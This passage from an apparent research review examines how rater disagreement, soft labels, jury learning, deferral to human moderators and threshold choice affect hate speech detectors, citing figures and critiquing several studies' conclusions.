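The detector trained without the disputed tweets may have done worse partly for other reasons. Raters agreed mostly about tweets without hate speech, so discarding the disputed ones left a smaller training set with a lower share of hate speech, which may have led the detector to flag too few tweets. Comparing training sets of the same size and with the same share of hate speech, with and without disputed tweets, would show how much those tweets add.

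Tied votes added almost nothing. The best of eight methods that used them scored 84.1 on the broader test, compared with 83.9 for the better of two methods that left them out. Dehghan and colleagues report no margins of error, and the best of eight results will usually look good partly by luck. They also say that when the detector had to choose between four categories, training with ties gave better results on unanimous tweets than training only on unanimous tweets. Their table shows the opposite, with 80.7 for training with ties and 83.0 for training without them.

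Three raters could tie on a yes/no question because, under the paper's formula, a rater who ticked two hateful categories cast two votes for "hate speech". If one rater ticked both "swearing" and "threats" while the other two saw no hate speech, the vote was tied two to two, although most raters had said no. Counting ties as not hateful matched the majority's judgment in such cases. The researchers also tried a fairer version in which each rater had one vote to divide among categories.

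### Quick ratings of strength

The Turkish raters also scored the strength of each tweet's hate speech from 0 to 10, with little guidance. The average score rose from 0.15 for tweets in the "no hate speech" category to 4.59 for discrimination and 6.26 for threats. But individual scores in every hateful category ranged from 0 to 10.

A detector trained to predict the average rating had a root mean squared error of 1.60. This error is nearly as large as the gap between the average ratings for discrimination and threats, so the detector could not reliably distinguish the two by strength.

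The researchers then counted a tweet as hateful if its average rating was above 0.5. The detector trained on the ratings reached a macro F1 of 78.4, compared with 77.1 for one trained only on the yes/no labels. Combining the two gave 79.0. The ratings therefore contain a little information that the yes/no labels don't.

Detectors scored lower on the rating task than on the task with detailed categories. Dehghan and colleagues blame the rating task's thin instructions, but the two tasks also define hate speech differently. In the rating task, a tweet could count as hateful even if two of its three raters saw no hate speech, because ratings of 0, 0 and 2 average 0.67. Training only on tweets whose raters agreed lowered scores by about half a point on this task, compared with about ten on the other.

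The paper calls strength ratings a fast alternative to detailed labels but gives no timings. The raters who gave them also worked with the detailed guidelines, which may have made their strength ratings more consistent. The results are better evidence for adding a strength question to detailed labels than for replacing the labels.

### Soft labels and separate outputs for each rater

Most methods for keeping disagreement in the training data predate 2025. In 2021, Uma and colleagues surveyed many experiments with soft labels, which generally made detectors' confidence more realistic. In 2022, Davani and colleagues popularised detectors with one output per rater and reported that these recovered minority views. Neither method improved accuracy in the HateXplain results, but that collection is a hard test for separate outputs because only three workers rated each post, while the final verdict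 averaged the predicted answers of 106.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested separate outputs under better conditions. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. For each dialect, the same three native speakers judged whether each comment was sexist. The raters disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. The researchers trained two Arabic language models in each of the three ways and repeated each training run three times. The table shows the two models' average results on 1,347 test comments.

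| Training | Macro F1 | Average gap between predicted and actual share of "sexist" votes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.765 | 25 points |
| Soft labels | 0.774 | 23 points |
| One output per rater | 0.774 | 22 points |

Neither alternative clearly changed the macro F1 in any of 16 comparisons with majority labels, as expected from the calculation with panels of five at a cut-off of 0.5. The predicted shares improved slightly on average, but most of those differences could also be due to chance.

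Soft labels mostly made predictions less extreme, which usually brought them closer to the raters' votes on disputed comments and moved them further away on unanimous ones. A detector can get this result by making every prediction less extreme, without learning which comments divide people. Bazaid and Zubiaga checked how often a detector ranked a disputed comment as more doubtful than a unanimous one. The trained models did so 58% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 60% for a simple program based on word frequencies. Predicting which posts will divide raters was no easier here than in the experiments by Zhang and Çöltekin.

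Three votes are a poor estimate of public opinion. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) corrects for this when testing hate speech detectors on TikTok content. If k of n raters say "yes", the estimated probability is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2) instead of k ÷ n. Three out of three then gives 0.80 and six out of six gives 0.875, so a unanimous vote counts for more when more people cast it. The paper scores detectors against these probabilities as well as against majority labels. Using the probabilities reduces the penalty for disagreeing with a narrow majority.

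A single accuracy score can also hide the kind of errors a detector makes. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared the trained models with GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model that received the raters' definition of sexism and a few examples. It scored 0.799, and the better of the trained models scored 0.771 with majority labels. But 71% to 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false alarms, while the trained models' errors split fairly evenly between false alarms and misses.

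In one of the researchers' groups of errors, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged 89 comments that both trained models classified correctly. Of these, 35 gave religious or modesty advice to women, and all three raters had called 23 of the 35 not sexist. The trained models more often missed stereotypes that appeared within a longer story or were presented as advice about women's roles. A platform that chose between the systems by score alone would also be choosing, perhaps without noticing, which of these groups of users would have their comments misclassified.

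### Detectors for chosen groups

A majority label can differ from the judgment of the people a post is about. Dehghan and colleagues repeat an example from Fleisig and colleagues (2023) in which seven people rate a remark that women belong in the kitchen. Four men find it inoffensive, while one man and both women find it offensive, so the majority label is "not offensive".

One response to rater disagreement is to train detectors on the labels of particular groups. According to Dehghan and colleagues, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) grouped raters with similar backgrounds and found that detectors trained on one group's labels did better than a detector trained on everyone's, mainly because they missed fewer hateful posts. Any detector can miss fewer posts by flagging more, so that alone doesn't make it better. Casola and colleagues (2023) combined several groups' detectors and got mixed results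 for hate speech.

Wich and colleagues (2021) grouped raters by how they tended to judge posts, calling one group optimistic and the other pessimistic. A detector trained on the optimistic group's labels scored 87.5% when tested against that group's labels and 64.5% against the pessimistic group's. Both groups had judged the same posts, so the 23-point difference comes entirely from which group's labels were treated as correct.

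Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes this choice explicit. The software predicts each rater's answer, and the platform decides who sits on an imaginary jury. Suppose it predicts that 70% of women and 40% of men would call a post hateful. On a jury with equal numbers of women and men, 55% would say "hateful". If only a quarter of the jurors are women, the same predictions give 47.5%, so the majority no longer calls the post hateful.

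The newer studies don't test jury learning on hate speech. The method needs information about workers' backgrounds, which HateXplain doesn't have. The Turkish study came closest. It averaged two detectors, a lenient one trained with ties counted as the less hateful label and a sensitive one trained with ties counted as the more hateful. This did no better than the simpler methods, but the detectors' training labels differed only on tied tweets, so they were a poor imitation of groups with different experiences.

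Members of a group also disagree with one another, as the Black raters in the Berkeley data did, so a detector built for one group would still have to classify many posts on which that group's raters were split.

### Passing uncertain posts to people

A platform can also withhold the automatic decision when the detector is unsure and send the post to a human moderator. The right confidence cut-off depends on how good a correct decision is, how bad a wrong one is and how much harm a delay does. If c is the probability that the detector is right, an automatic decision is worthwhile when

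c > (value of withholding − value of a wrong decision) ÷ (value of a right decision − value of a wrong decision)

*How do you feel?* tried to measure these values with 160 participants, 24 of them in a pilot. Participants saw 40 tweets and an invented platform's decisions about them, then said how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each decision. Half of the 136 people in the main study used magnitude estimation and the other half used a 100-level scale. The researchers rescaled each person's magnitude estimates by that person's largest one, so that they all fell between −100 and 100.

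| Decision | Value, magnitude estimation | Value, 100-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flags a hateful tweet | 18.2 | 77.0 |
| Correctly leaves a harmless tweet | 36.3 | 86.3 |
| Wrongly flags a harmless tweet | −16.7 | −51.0 |
| Misses a hateful tweet | −28.1 | −62.4 |
| Withholds the decision | −4.8 | −16.4 |

The researchers write that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent user punished. This contradicts their figures, in which missed hate speech has the worse value on both scales.

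With the magnitude estimates, the formula gives confidence cut-offs of 34% for flagging a tweet and 36% for leaving it up. A detector that picks the more likely of two answers is always at least 50% confident, so it should never withhold a decision. The researchers' simulations with three detectors gave nearly the same result. In five of six cases, the best policy was to accept every automatic decision, and in the sixth it was to withhold 4% of them.

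They then gave correct decisions a value of zero, reasoning that users should be able to take them for granted. This raised the cut-offs to 71% and 83%. The simulations used one cut-off for both kinds of decision. In them, the detectors now withheld 20% to 32% of decisions, and their accuracy on the rest rose from about 85% to 92–93%. But on tweets from a different collection, the best policy was to withhold at least 98% of decisions. The share of decisions left to moderators therefore ranged from none to nearly all, depending on how the researchers valued correct decisions and how closely the posts resembled the training data.

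Magnitude estimation produced an alpha of 0.78 across all decisions, compared with 0.44 for the 100-level scale. Much of that agreement probably reflects the obvious difference between right and wrong decisions. Alpha was only 0.07 among correct decisions to flag hateful tweets and −0.31 for withheld decisions. The researchers treated the labels from an existing collection as the truth, but some participants apparently did not find all the "hateful" tweets hateful. Those participants would have objected to decisions the researchers counted as correct, which lowers the measured value of flagging hate speech.

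Human review does not resolve disagreement between raters. If 60% of trained moderators would remove a post, whether it is removed depends on which moderator reviews it. Review helps most with posts that are hard for the detector to classify but easy for people, such as a clear threat in slang that is new to the detector.

### Choosing a threshold for a whole platform

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* examined 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, sampled from eight languages and four countries. Three trained native speakers judged each tweet according to Twitter's rules. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. On average, 0.29% of the tweets in a language were hateful.

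Such a low prevalence makes a threshold much harder to choose. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a test collection where half the posts are hateful, 99% of its flags are correct. If only 0.29% of 100,000 posts are hateful, it catches 232 of the 290 hateful posts but also flags 997 others, so only 19% of its flags are correct.

The researchers found no threshold in any language that gave both few false alarms and few misses. GPT-5.1, which answered yes or no instead of giving a score, found much of the hate speech only by also flagging many harmless tweets. Of the 0.5% of tweets that the other detectors scored highest, 38% were offensive but not hateful. This category was the largest source of false alarms, and it was also the one HateXplain's workers disagreed about most often.

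The detectors were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Roughly one tweet in 22 in that group would be hateful, compared with one in 345 in a random sample. Moderators working from the top would therefore find far more hate speech in the same time. However, most of the rankings came from Perspective API, which platforms will have to replace after 2026.

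The researchers simulated a review queue ordered by

hatefulness score × log(1 + engagement)

where engagement is the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. Reach is a useful guide because the 11% of hateful tweets with the most engagement received 80% of all engagement with hateful tweets. With the number of moderators that Twitter had reported, the queue would have prevented 24.5% of this engagement on average across six languages. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

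These estimates assume that moderators act soon after a tweet appears and recognise every hateful tweet they review. The second assumption is optimistic when trained raters reach a kappa of only 0.50. The simulation therefore gives each tweet three reviewers, but two mistaken reviewers can still outvote a correct one.

Twitter does not seem to have been more likely to remove clear cases. Five months later, 20.4% of the tweets that all three raters had called hateful were gone, compared with 22.5% of those that two had called hateful and 21.3% of those that only one had. Each group contained between 103 and 169 tweets, which may have been too few to show a modest preference for removing clear cases.

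### One decision per post

Preserving the raters' disagreement may seem pointless in practice, because a platform must either leave a post up or take it down.

The objection is right about removal, but the platform can keep a graded score until it has to act. It can use the score to order the review queue, as in the Twitter simulation. It can also use the score to choose between responses such as a warning, lower visibility or removal, as long as it knows what the score measures. A score of 0.6 could mean that the post is moderately hateful, that 60% of people are predicted to call it hateful, or that the detector is uncertain. Moderate hatefulness may justify a milder response, while uncertainty about a possible death threat is a reason for someone to read the post quickly.

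The cut-off for removing a post depends on how the possible outcomes are valued, not on the detector's score. Using the values from the magnitude estimates, a platform that must decide without human review should remove a post when the probability that it is hateful exceeds 53% if correct decisions count as well as errors, or 37% if only errors count. A detector can estimate that probability, but the platform or a legislator has to decide how bad each error is and whose view of hatefulness the estimate should represent.

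Ordering the queue also involves a choice of values. The Twitter formula ranks a tweet with a hatefulness score of 0.3 and 100 likes above one with a score of 0.9 and a single like. This makes sense if the aim is to reduce how many people see hate speech, but less sense if the second tweet threatens the one person who reads it.

A cut-off chosen for one detector may not suit another. In the Italian comparison, the share of tweets labelled hateful depended heavily on the cut-off. The detectors were trained on labels collected with different screen layouts, and a fixed cut-off seemed to suit some of them better than others. A platform that changes its detector, its rules or the instrument used to collect its training labels should therefore choose the cut-off again, using a random sample of its own recent posts.
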